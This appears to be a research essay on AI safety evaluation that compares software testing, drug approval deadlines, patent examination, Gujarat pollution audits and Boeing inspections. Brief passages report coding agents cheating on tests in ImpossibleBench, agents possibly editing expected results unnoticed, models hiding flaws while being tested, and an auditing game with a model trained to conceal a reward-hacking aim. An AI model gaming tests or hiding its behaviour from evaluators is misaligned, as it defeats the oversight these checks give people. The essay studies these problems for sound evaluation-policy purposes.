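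Later that year Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured the behaviour in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so any pass meant it had taken a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to nearly zero.

Newer models may cheat less but still have the tendency to cheat. In peralice's experiments, Claude Fable 5.2 had a good record on a benchmark built to catch cheating, but that record was a poor guide to its behaviour on an ordinary programming task. Similarly, in Hoffman's cases, a high pass rate did not reliably indicate good software.

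The cause is also similar, since training rewards an agent for passing tests just as a bonus might reward a tester. Hoffman's colleagues had to negotiate before they changed the expected results, but an agent can change them in seconds, perhaps without anyone noticing. A company that uses coding agents to write or maintain its safety evaluations therefore needs to keep the expected answers where the agents cannot change them.

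### What carries over to safety evaluation

The ways of manipulating records carry over most directly, because they hardly depend on what people are testing. A safety team could divide one test into many, leave out tests it could not run, or reclassify a failure as a duplicate. Much the same defences apply. The team can define a test before seeing any results, report how many tests did not run, and keep every reclassified finding on the record. Executives should also be suspicious if the number of open problems always stays just under the limit, as it did in the 40-module project.

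Austin's argument probably applies more strongly to AI companies. A release gate can never be purely informational, because its purpose is to hold back models that fail. Even when staff run a test only to learn something, the results may end up in a public system card, where they affect the company's reputation. Staff therefore have good reason to expect that someone will eventually judge them by those results.

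Users usually find important software bugs soon after release, which gives software testing a major advantage that safety evaluation often lacks. Because customers rarely complained, Kaner could tell that the testers with low bug counts had done well, and Khomh and colleagues could compare crashes before and after Mozilla's change. If a company's measures become misleading, it will often find out from complaints within weeks. Users also expose common AI failures, for example by posting jailbreaks online.

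Judging evaluators by the problems that appear after release does not work for rare catastrophes. If a flaw has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, the first year has a 99% chance of passing without one. A company that missed the flaw will then have the same record as one whose model never had it, and both may conclude that their evaluators are doing a good job.

Coverage is also harder to define for an AI model. A tool can list the lines of a program that no test has run, but nobody has a complete list of what a model might do. A safety team that reported 90% coverage would have had to decide for itself what the other 10% was. Mutation testing adapts more easily, because evaluators can train a known flaw into a model and see whether their tests find it, though estimating how many real flaws they have missed takes further assumptions. Ordinary software rarely behaves differently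 because someone is testing it, but a model might hide a planted flaw during the test. Evaluators would then learn whether their tests can detect a flaw that the model is hiding.

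## Does pressure to release faster reduce what reviewers catch?

Finding a flaw takes time, whether someone planted it or it got there by accident. Suppose testers have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw on each day they work. Their chance of finding it within d days is

1 − 0.95ᵈ

Thirty days of testing would find the flaw 79% of the time, and five days only 23%.

This model omits several factors. Testers need time to get access and set up their tools. If that takes three days, they have only two useful days in a five-day test and a 10% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 75% in a thirty-day test. Flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. Testers will usually find an obvious one, with a 20% chance of turning up each day, within five days, but they will miss one that no existing method can detect, however long they test. A team that has run out of ideas may learn little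 from another week, and a large team with automated tests can do more in a day than a small one in a month. The model also assumes that somebody acts on what the testers find.

The best evidence on whether reviewers miss more when they work faster comes from drug regulators and patent offices, where many reviewers have worked under time pressure and researchers could study how their decisions turned out.

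### The US drug deadlines

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding on a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was 12 months for most drugs and six months for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments. The 12-month deadline fell to 10 months in 1997.

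Congress gave the FDA a formal target for how quickly to review new drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law required the agency to meet the deadlines, but Congress linked renewal of the fees that helped fund reviews to the agency's record of meeting them. By 2008 the fees covered about half the cost of new drug reviews. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, so patients got useful drugs much sooner.

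In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, published a study of the deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They examined 313 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved in the last two months before a deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the other 216. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label.

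Carpenter acknowledged to the Wall Street Journal that "you can't point to any single case" and say that two more months would have made the difference. He thought Congress would do better to pay for more reviewers than to rely on deadlines. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, denied that the deadlines affected safety. She called them "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Earlier that year, another official had told managers they could miss a deadline if necessary.

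The FDA also said that its own records of approval dates differed from Carpenter's. He published corrected figures that July, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had a problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. This made the drugs approved near a deadline three times as likely to have a problem, down from more than four times in the earlier figures. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said the agency had also missed "a whole bunch". He put his data online with a 151-page memo.

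The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with problems in one group and 11 in the other. With numbers this small, a few disputed dates can change the rates a lot. If four of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 11% and 7%.

### The second study and the reply

In a larger 2012 study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first tested whether the deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. Using 1,034 drugs approved since 1950, they estimated the chance, in each month of a review, that the agency would approve a drug still waiting for a decision.

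For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. For other drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it to 10. It is hard to think of anything but the deadline that would have moved the peak this way.

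Among 337 drugs approved under the deadlines, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with the other drugs. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) They also attracted more safety alerts. The comparison allowed for the disease, the company's experience, the year, how many earlier drugs treated the same condition, and whether the drug had priority.

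The estimates are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The published standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 9 for black box warnings. Both ranges exclude 1, the value that would mean no difference, but the figure of "6.9 times" does not deserve much weight.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from rushing the last few weeks of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers on difficult cases and settles the wording of the label, including doses and warnings. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector, staff complained that the deadlines left too little time for this work. The FDA was less likely to consult an advisory committee about drugs reviewed under deadlines than about earlier ones. The rate may have been even lower for drugs approved just before a deadline, but only one of the two statistical models clearly supported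 this. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, a rushed reviewer may approve the same drug as an unhurried one but give doctors worse instructions for using it.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety*. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's response to the 2008 study. The three objected that the 2012 paper's data contained several clear errors and that its analysis left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added such variables, the link between time constraints and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

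Some of the same researchers later studied the question again using the FDA's internal records. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, followed 219 drugs until July 2016. Eleven had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new black box warnings. Neither the review time window nor the size of the clinical trials predicted either outcome. Priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely to get a new warning, but this doesn't show that their shorter reviews were the cause, because priority drugs also differ from ordinary ones in what they treat and how much doctors already know about them. The researchers concluded that reviewers may be unable to spot such problems before approval with the data they now have, in which case extra time would not help.

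The critics disputed the link to safety, so the finding that regulators bunch their approvals just before a deadline still stands. The claim that those approvals are more dangerous is plausible but unproven. It depends on a few dozen bad outcomes and how researchers classify them, and some analyses support it while others don't. The FDA's economists had better access to the records, but they worked for the agency under criticism. They found no significant link, though a moderate one could easily go undetected in a sample with 11 withdrawals.

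The studies also provide little evidence on whether a shorter review is worse on average. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved at different points under the same deadlines. An agency could have short deadlines and enough staff to meet them comfortably, or have long deadlines and always leave reviews to the last minute. The researchers acknowledge that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because they got drugs to patients sooner.

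### Rushing without a deadline

Most pressure on AI evaluators seems to be informal, so a study of drug approvals made without an official quota is closer to their situation. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020; published 2021) covers more than three decades of approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19% of approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Regulators also approved about 50% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

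The official rules can't easily explain the December rush in approvals. Agencies set different time limits for reviews, and each period starts when a company applies, not on January 1. The FDA reports its output for a financial year that ends in September, so a hidden annual quota should have produced a rush then. Approvals also rose before holidays in the places that celebrate them. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in America but not elsewhere, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia.

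Cohen and colleagues think regulators were trying to finish pending reviews before the end of the year. Agencies approved especially many drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The American estimate is only borderline statistically significant, but the European one is firmer. Reports of harm were also more common for drugs approved at the end of a month, and for American drugs approved just before Thanksgiving.

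The researchers checked several other explanations. December drugs were not more novel, so regulators did not seem to be saving the hardest cases for last. Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, but adjusting for the size of the American market made no important difference. Companies also did not seem to time risky applications for a lenient December, because drugs due for a decision that month, based on their application dates, had no more reports than others.

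They also made a rough estimate of the harm. American and European regulators approved about 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months had about 1,200 reports each. In the United States, 7.6% of reports involved a death. This gives

77 × 1,200 × 20% × 7.6% ≈ 1,400 deaths a year

Other assumptions raised the figure to as many as 9,000. These numbers are much less certain than the December surge. Someone who reports a patient's death after the patient took a drug suspects a connection but usually can't prove it, and many harmful effects go unreported. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a more relaxed review could do some good, but as Cohen and colleagues point out, there would then be no reason to relax it only in December.

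Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators in a hurry lean towards approving more drugs, rather than rejecting more, because everyone can count approvals at once, while the harm may take years to appear. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, and nobody sees the injuries it prevented. An AI evaluator who delays a launch is in much the same position.

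They propose a "holding tank", in which the agency would re-examine any drug approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday, before the drug went on sale. They also propose limiting approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous eleven. AI companies release too few major models for a monthly limit to make sense, but they could adopt the holding tank. A company might require a second review, after the rush, of any model cleared in the last few days before a planned launch. Because this would delay the launch, the rule would work only if executives could not waive it to keep the date.

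### Patent examiners with less time

The clearest evidence that reviewers catch less when they have less time comes from the US Patent Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, and must grant the patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it. An application therefore passes if the examiner finds nothing wrong, as in many safety evaluations. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used 1.4 million applications to measure what happens when the same examiner gets less time.

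Examiners get less time for each application when they are promoted, because the office expects senior staff to work faster. These are the hours allowed per application in two fields.

| Examiner's grade | Artificial intelligence | Compound tools |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 (junior) | 45.1 | 19.7 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 |
| GS-14 (senior) | 23.4 | 10.2 |

Frakes and Wasserman followed individual patent examiners through their careers, so their results don't depend on comparing strict examiners with lenient ones. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners don't start receiving better inventions. As promotions cut examiners' time per application by about half, their grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. If every examiner had as much time as the most junior ones, the patent office's overall grant rate would fall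 by about 14 percentage points.

The grant rate jumped after a promotion and then fell as the examiner spent more years at the new grade. For examiners who had been at the top grade for nine years or more, the rate was about 7 percentage points lower than in their first years there. Experience therefore doesn't explain the jump. With more years at a grade, examiners seem to have become better at finding reasons to refuse a patent, until another promotion left them less time to do so.

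Examiners with less time also seem to have searched less, since they contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in each patent. Fewer of their rejections were for obviousness, which takes longer to argue because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents. The extra patents seem to have been worse. Owners were about 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if its examiner was at the top grade than if the same examiner had been at the junior grade.

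The two highest promotions also reduced supervision of an examiner's work, which could explain part of the increase in grant rates at those grades. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that changed only the time allowed. A more basic uncertainty is that nobody knows the correct decision on each application. If examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, as Frakes and Wasserman assume, then the additional grants are mostly mistakes.

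Even if these patents are mistakes, preventing them may not be worth the cost. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) presents the objection that owners never license, commercialise or litigate more than 90% of patents, so expecting perfection from the patent office is irrational. But in later work on secondary drug patents, Frakes and Wasserman found that the benefits of closer examination, including lower drug prices and fewer lawsuits, greatly outweighed the cost. The objection is weaker still for a leading AI model, which millions of people may start using on the day of its release.

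The patent study is better evidence than the drug studies because its sample is very large and the same people worked under different time limits. Its result also fits the economic theory that people under pressure cut back on open-ended search first. But patent examiners usually work alone with documents, while AI evaluators work in teams and can automate much of their work, so the size of the effect may be very different for AI evaluators.

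### How long AI companies test their models

Most public information about testing time comes from journalists and the testers who spoke to them. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. Staff said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team thought the week had been long enough to finish the tests, but agreed that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

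The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that, according to testers inside and outside OpenAI, the time they had to examine a new model had fallen from months to days. They had six months to test GPT-4, which was released in 2023, and one tester recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week for o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

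By July 2026, some outside testers were telling Axios that they had days instead of weeks to test models. The article doesn't include a response from any company. METR had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, which was longer than the shortest periods those testers described but much shorter than the six months for GPT-4.

OpenAI's point about automation is worth taking seriously, since a program can run in an hour what a person with a spreadsheet might have done in a week. But in the opening example, five days of testing would match thirty only if automation raised the chance of finding the flaw each day from 5% to about 27%. An increase that large is believable for routine tests, such as sending a model thousands of harmful requests. It is less believable when a tester notices something odd and spends several days working out what it means, although AI assistants may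 be speeding that up too.

More time would not solve every problem either. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. An evaluator without that money could not build the test even with more time. Outside evaluators' testing time also depends on the access that developers choose to give them.

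These accounts suggest that testing periods have become shorter, but they don't establish a reliable trend. The 2024 report concerned a company's own staff, the 2025 one covered staff and outsiders, and the 2026 one covered only outsiders. People unhappy with a schedule are also more likely to contact a journalist. Companies could resolve the question by stating in each system card when testers received the model, when they finished, how many there were and how much computing power they used.

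No study has yet linked the time spent testing AI models to failures after release. Such a study would be difficult to do well because companies release only a few major models a year and may spend longer testing the ones that worry them most, which could make long testing look harmful. Short testing might look harmless because the models that get it worried companies less to begin with, or because the failures it missed had not yet happened. Mozilla's faster Firefox releases did not clearly lead to more bugs, and OpenAI's evaluators stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra despite the company's hurried culture. The patent evidence makes it likely that very short testing misses more, but nobody knows how much more.

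### Minimum waiting periods

If hurry is the problem, a company can set a minimum time instead of a maximum. Anthropic did something like this in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay of at least six weeks would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

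When Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to work that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The move may matter more than the six weeks, because a delay in which everyone kept doing the same work would have improved safety very little. If the employees who moved stayed for only those six weeks, the company would still gain over 600 person-weeks of work in the new areas.

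However, this delay comes before training, so it gives evaluators no extra days with the finished model. Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to giving them that time. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The wait applies to use inside the company, where a dangerous model could do harm before any customer sees it. If testers used all 14 days, they would have a 51% chance of finding the flaw in the opening example.

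If Anthropic's competitors carry on as before, the six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI in general. Amodei wants other companies to slow down too, and if they all did, the effect would presumably be larger.

But even a delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives could give staff time to fix a serious weakness in the company's security. It is too early to know whether this delay will do that, because the new model's training has not begun.

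Setting a minimum period for testing before release would have some advantages over letting each launch team decide how long to test. Evaluators would not have to argue for every extra day, and staff would gain nothing by finishing early. Outsiders could check whether a company had tested for the full period more easily than they could judge the quality of its tests. If several companies adopted the same minimum, none would fall behind the others by observing it.

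A fixed testing period also doesn't guarantee careful testing. A team could run its usual five days of tests and leave the model alone for the rest of the month. Companies might come to treat the minimum as normal, even for a model that needed much longer. One period can't suit both a minor update and a model with a new and dangerous ability, but setting different periods would give companies a reason to describe major changes as minor ones.

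Much would depend on when the required testing period starts. If evaluators receive an early snapshot while training continues, they may have a month with the model but only two days with the version customers will use. The period should begin when the company has finished training and testers have working access, and it should restart if the company changes the model substantially. A company that fixed a serious flaw on the last day would then have to wait again before release. That is right for safety, but it would also give the company a reason to leave smaller flaws unfixed, so the rule would need to allow a shorter repeat test for limited fixes.

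## Do evaluators report more truthfully when someone else hires, pays and checks them?

Extra testing time does little good if evaluators don't want to report what they find. The evidence that AI evaluators soften their findings to please developers is mostly testimony, which can't show what the same evaluators would have written if someone else had hired them. Four economists made that comparison in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They and the state's pollution regulator decided by lottery which factories could keep choosing their own auditors.

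### How the old audits worked

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required yearly environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. An audit firm visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the firm.

The court's added safeguards required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike them off for false reports. Yet Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper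 measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

The researchers tested this with back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges arrived without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. For airborne particles such as soot, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of their readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and 7% as above it. The back-checkers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

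The back-checks did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings did, so the auditors' cluster can't be explained by plants cleaning their emissions only as much as the law requires. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors did. Auditors seem to have written down a figure just inside the limit even for some clean plants, perhaps because that was cheaper than measuring. The reports therefore hid both which plants were clean and which were breaking the law.

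### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The lottery left 240 plants in the old system and moved 233 to a new one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid them 45,000 rupees per audit whatever they reported, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Back-checkers repeated a random 20% of the readings, and auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not when it would happen. In the first year there was no specified penalty for inaccuracy. In the second, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

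Late in the second year, the researchers back-checked plants in both groups. These figures, calculated from their estimates, combine all the air and water pollutants.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and a pass became correspondingly stronger evidence of compliance. The following estimates assume that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. Under the old system, about 65% of readings over the limit passed (28.8 ÷ 44.3), so a reading within the limit was only 1.5 times as likely to pass as one over it. Under the new system, about 14% of readings over the limit passed, and the ratio rose to about 7.

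The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two systems and found that those under the new one were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied.

Plants knew in advance when the auditor would come, so they could have run their filters harder that day. This might explain part of the gap between audits and surprise back-checks. But plants in both groups had this warning, and audits in the new system came much closer to the back-checks.

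In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The 0.21 estimate is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

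The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

### Independence or checking?

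The plants in the new system got every change at once, so the lottery can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business.

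When the second-year bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling during the first year. Random assignment, the flat fee and the back-checks were already in place, so the bonus probably made reports more truthful still. However, auditors also learned their first-year accuracy scores at about this time, and the mix of firms changed between the years. Either could explain some of the rise.

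Checking may also improve reports even when the evaluator isn't independent. After back-checkers had visited one of an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately on plants that still chose and paid it under the old system. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If it is right, a developer that chooses its own evaluators could still make their reports more reliable by letting someone else repeat a sample of the work.

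The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objects that the old system was a "straw-man" and that nobody needed an expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are better than ones chosen by the firms they audit. The direction of the result was predictable, but its size was not. The old arrangement in Gujarat seems absurd, but it is common elsewhere, including in AI, where developers usually choose their outside testers.

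### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them across the state in 2015, after the court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random, and they receive a set fee. But the board had still not introduced on-site back-checks four years after the rollout, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the trial. Officials read the audit reports instead. They gave no reason, though 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

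A reader can't tell from a report alone that a plausible number is false. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the CAG, examines 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. Their pollution figures did not match those from the board's own inspections or from continuous monitors. The CAG concluded that the scheme's "very purpose" had been defeated, mainly because the audit reports often left out total emissions and the public could not see the reports. The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they don't show that the environmental auditors had gone back to lying. The state had dropped the part of the reform that would have shown whether they had, while keeping the parts that software could run.

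India's 2025 national rules for environmental audits also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules need pooled fees and repeat audits, the other main parts of the Gujarat package.

### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

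Aircraft certification in the United States gives the manufacturer even more control over its inspectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to review every new design, so it authorises employees of companies such as Boeing to approve much of the work on its behalf. According to HeraldNet, almost 1,500 people did this at Boeing, all part-time. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries.

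The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, pushed the nose down. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of an 18-month investigation in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

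A whistleblower had given the committee a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, while the MAX was being certified. More than 520 of the employees with delegated authority took part, and 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of serving as both Boeing's experts and the FAA's representatives. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out to Congress that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but employees who know how to report it can still be afraid to.

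The survey measured what people felt and doesn't show that anyone approved an unsafe part as a result. The evidence that information failed to reach the regulator is more direct. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that some of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design adequately in response.

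The FAA also lacked an effective check on their work. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, although both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The inspector general concluded that the structure of Boeing's certification unit under the delegation programme (ODA) did "not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent".

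Congress strengthened the FAA's control over these employees in a 2020 law, but complaints continued. In 2021 the FAA questioned 32 of about 1,400 people in the unit, and 11 of the 32 described an environment that did not support independence (American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight*). One had refused to approve something and had to explain why to a manager. According to CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*, the employee indicated that the company then looked for someone else in the unit to approve it. Gujarat's factories had similarly looked for lenient auditors. Boeing told Stars and Stripes (2021) that it had reminded managers to respect the unit's independence and supported the FAA's plan to survey all its members.

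The 35% can't be compared with the 39% from 2016, because the FAA asked only a few people and Boeing had run the earlier survey itself. Later evidence suggests a partial improvement. An expert panel, whose report the FAA published in 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. It found that Boeing had reorganised the unit, leaving fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* reports that Boeing could still punish the unit's members through their salaries and furlough rankings. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

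Changing whom the inspectors reported to therefore left much of the pressure in place, because the same company still set their pay. That is a reason to ask who sets AI evaluators' pay, as well as whom they report to, at OpenAI after its reorganisation and elsewhere.

Having the regulator run a test instead of the manufacturer does not always make the test independent either. When the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

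Boeing is one company with no comparison group, and investigators looked at it because its planes had crashed. Other manufacturers may use delegated inspectors with less trouble. The Gujarat trial is much better evidence that changing who hires, pays and checks inspectors changes what they report. Boeing mainly shows that the pressure on inspectors can persist among highly trained people in a heavily regulated industry.

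### Models are harder to re-measure

A back-check in Gujarat cost little and produced a result that both sides could accept. AI is easier to check than a factory in one respect, because a second team can run the same prompts on an identical saved copy of the model, while a chimney's emissions vary from day to day.

For other AI tests, a second measurement reveals less about whether the first team reported truthfully. If a second team gets a model to carry out a cyberattack and the first could not, the first may not have tried hard or the second may have had a better idea. A model's tendency to misbehave is even harder to check, because two honest teams can agree and both be wrong if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Like the retests of Chicago's classrooms, back-checks can expose false reporting but not a poor test.

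### A similar trial for AI

An AI trial could measure the effects of independence and checking separately, which the Gujarat trial could not. Developers and a government body would agree on a list of evaluation jobs, each covering one model and one kind of risk, and assign every job at random to one of four groups.

| | No announced back-checks | One job in five back-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays the evaluator | Group A | Group B |
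| Outside body assigns and pays the evaluator | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A with C would show the effect of independence alone, and comparing A with B would show the effect of checking alone. If D, which combines them, did much better than either effect would predict, independence and checking would be most effective together, as Duflo and colleagues suspected. Each evaluator should work in several groups, so that researchers can compare the same evaluator's reports across them.

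A separate team would repeat a sample of jobs from every group, including those whose evaluators expected no check. The team would use the same saved copy of the model and have the same access, but would not know which group a job came from or its original result. The main outcome would be the share of results first reported as below a danger threshold that were above it when the job was repeated. Refusal rates and cyber tasks with a clear success condition would suit a first trial better than tests for hidden aims.

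A trial with roughly 37 jobs in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Gujarat, where false passes fell from 29% of readings to about 5%. For an effect half that size, it would need about 190 jobs in each group to have the same chance. These are minimums, because results from the same model resemble each other. Major releases are too few to supply that many jobs, so the trial would have to include minor updates and cover several risks for each model.

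The outside body would need money that developers could not withdraw after a bad result, perhaps from a levy on all developers. It would also have to pay enough for a thorough test, since Gujarat's old audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include. Few evaluators have the skills and security clearance for this work, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

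Developers may refuse to give randomly chosen evaluators access to an unreleased model. A single company could still run the top row of the table with its usual evaluators. For half of the jobs, an outside team would repeat a random fifth of the evaluators' work. The company would learn whether the prospect of a check changes what its evaluators report.

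## Can evaluators be judged by what they find?

A back-check can show that evaluators reported their results honestly, but honest evaluators may still have missed most of a model's flaws. The number of flaws they report is as unreliable a measure of their work as the number of bugs reported is for software testers. To judge how well evaluators searched, someone has to estimate how many flaws there were to find, or wait to see which ones turn up later.

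### Planting flaws on purpose

A company can plant seeded flaws and see how many its evaluators find, much as mutation testing does for ordinary software. Suppose it plants 20 flaws in a copy of its model. The evaluators find 12 of them, along with 9 real flaws that nobody planted. They have found 60% of the planted flaws. If they have also found 60% of the real ones, then

real flaws = 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15

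and 6 real flaws are still unseen.

This assumes that planted flaws are as easy to find as real ones. If real flaws are only half as likely to be found, the evaluators have found 30% of them, so there are 30 in total and 21 remain unseen. The estimate also depends on luck, since evaluators who find 12 of 20 planted flaws could have a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%. That range by itself would put the number of real flaws between 11 and 25.

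In an auditing game, one group of AI researchers hides a bad behaviour in a model and another group, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim, reward hacking, and trained it not to reveal it. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but with one hidden aim and four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also couldn't repeat the same game once they knew the answer.

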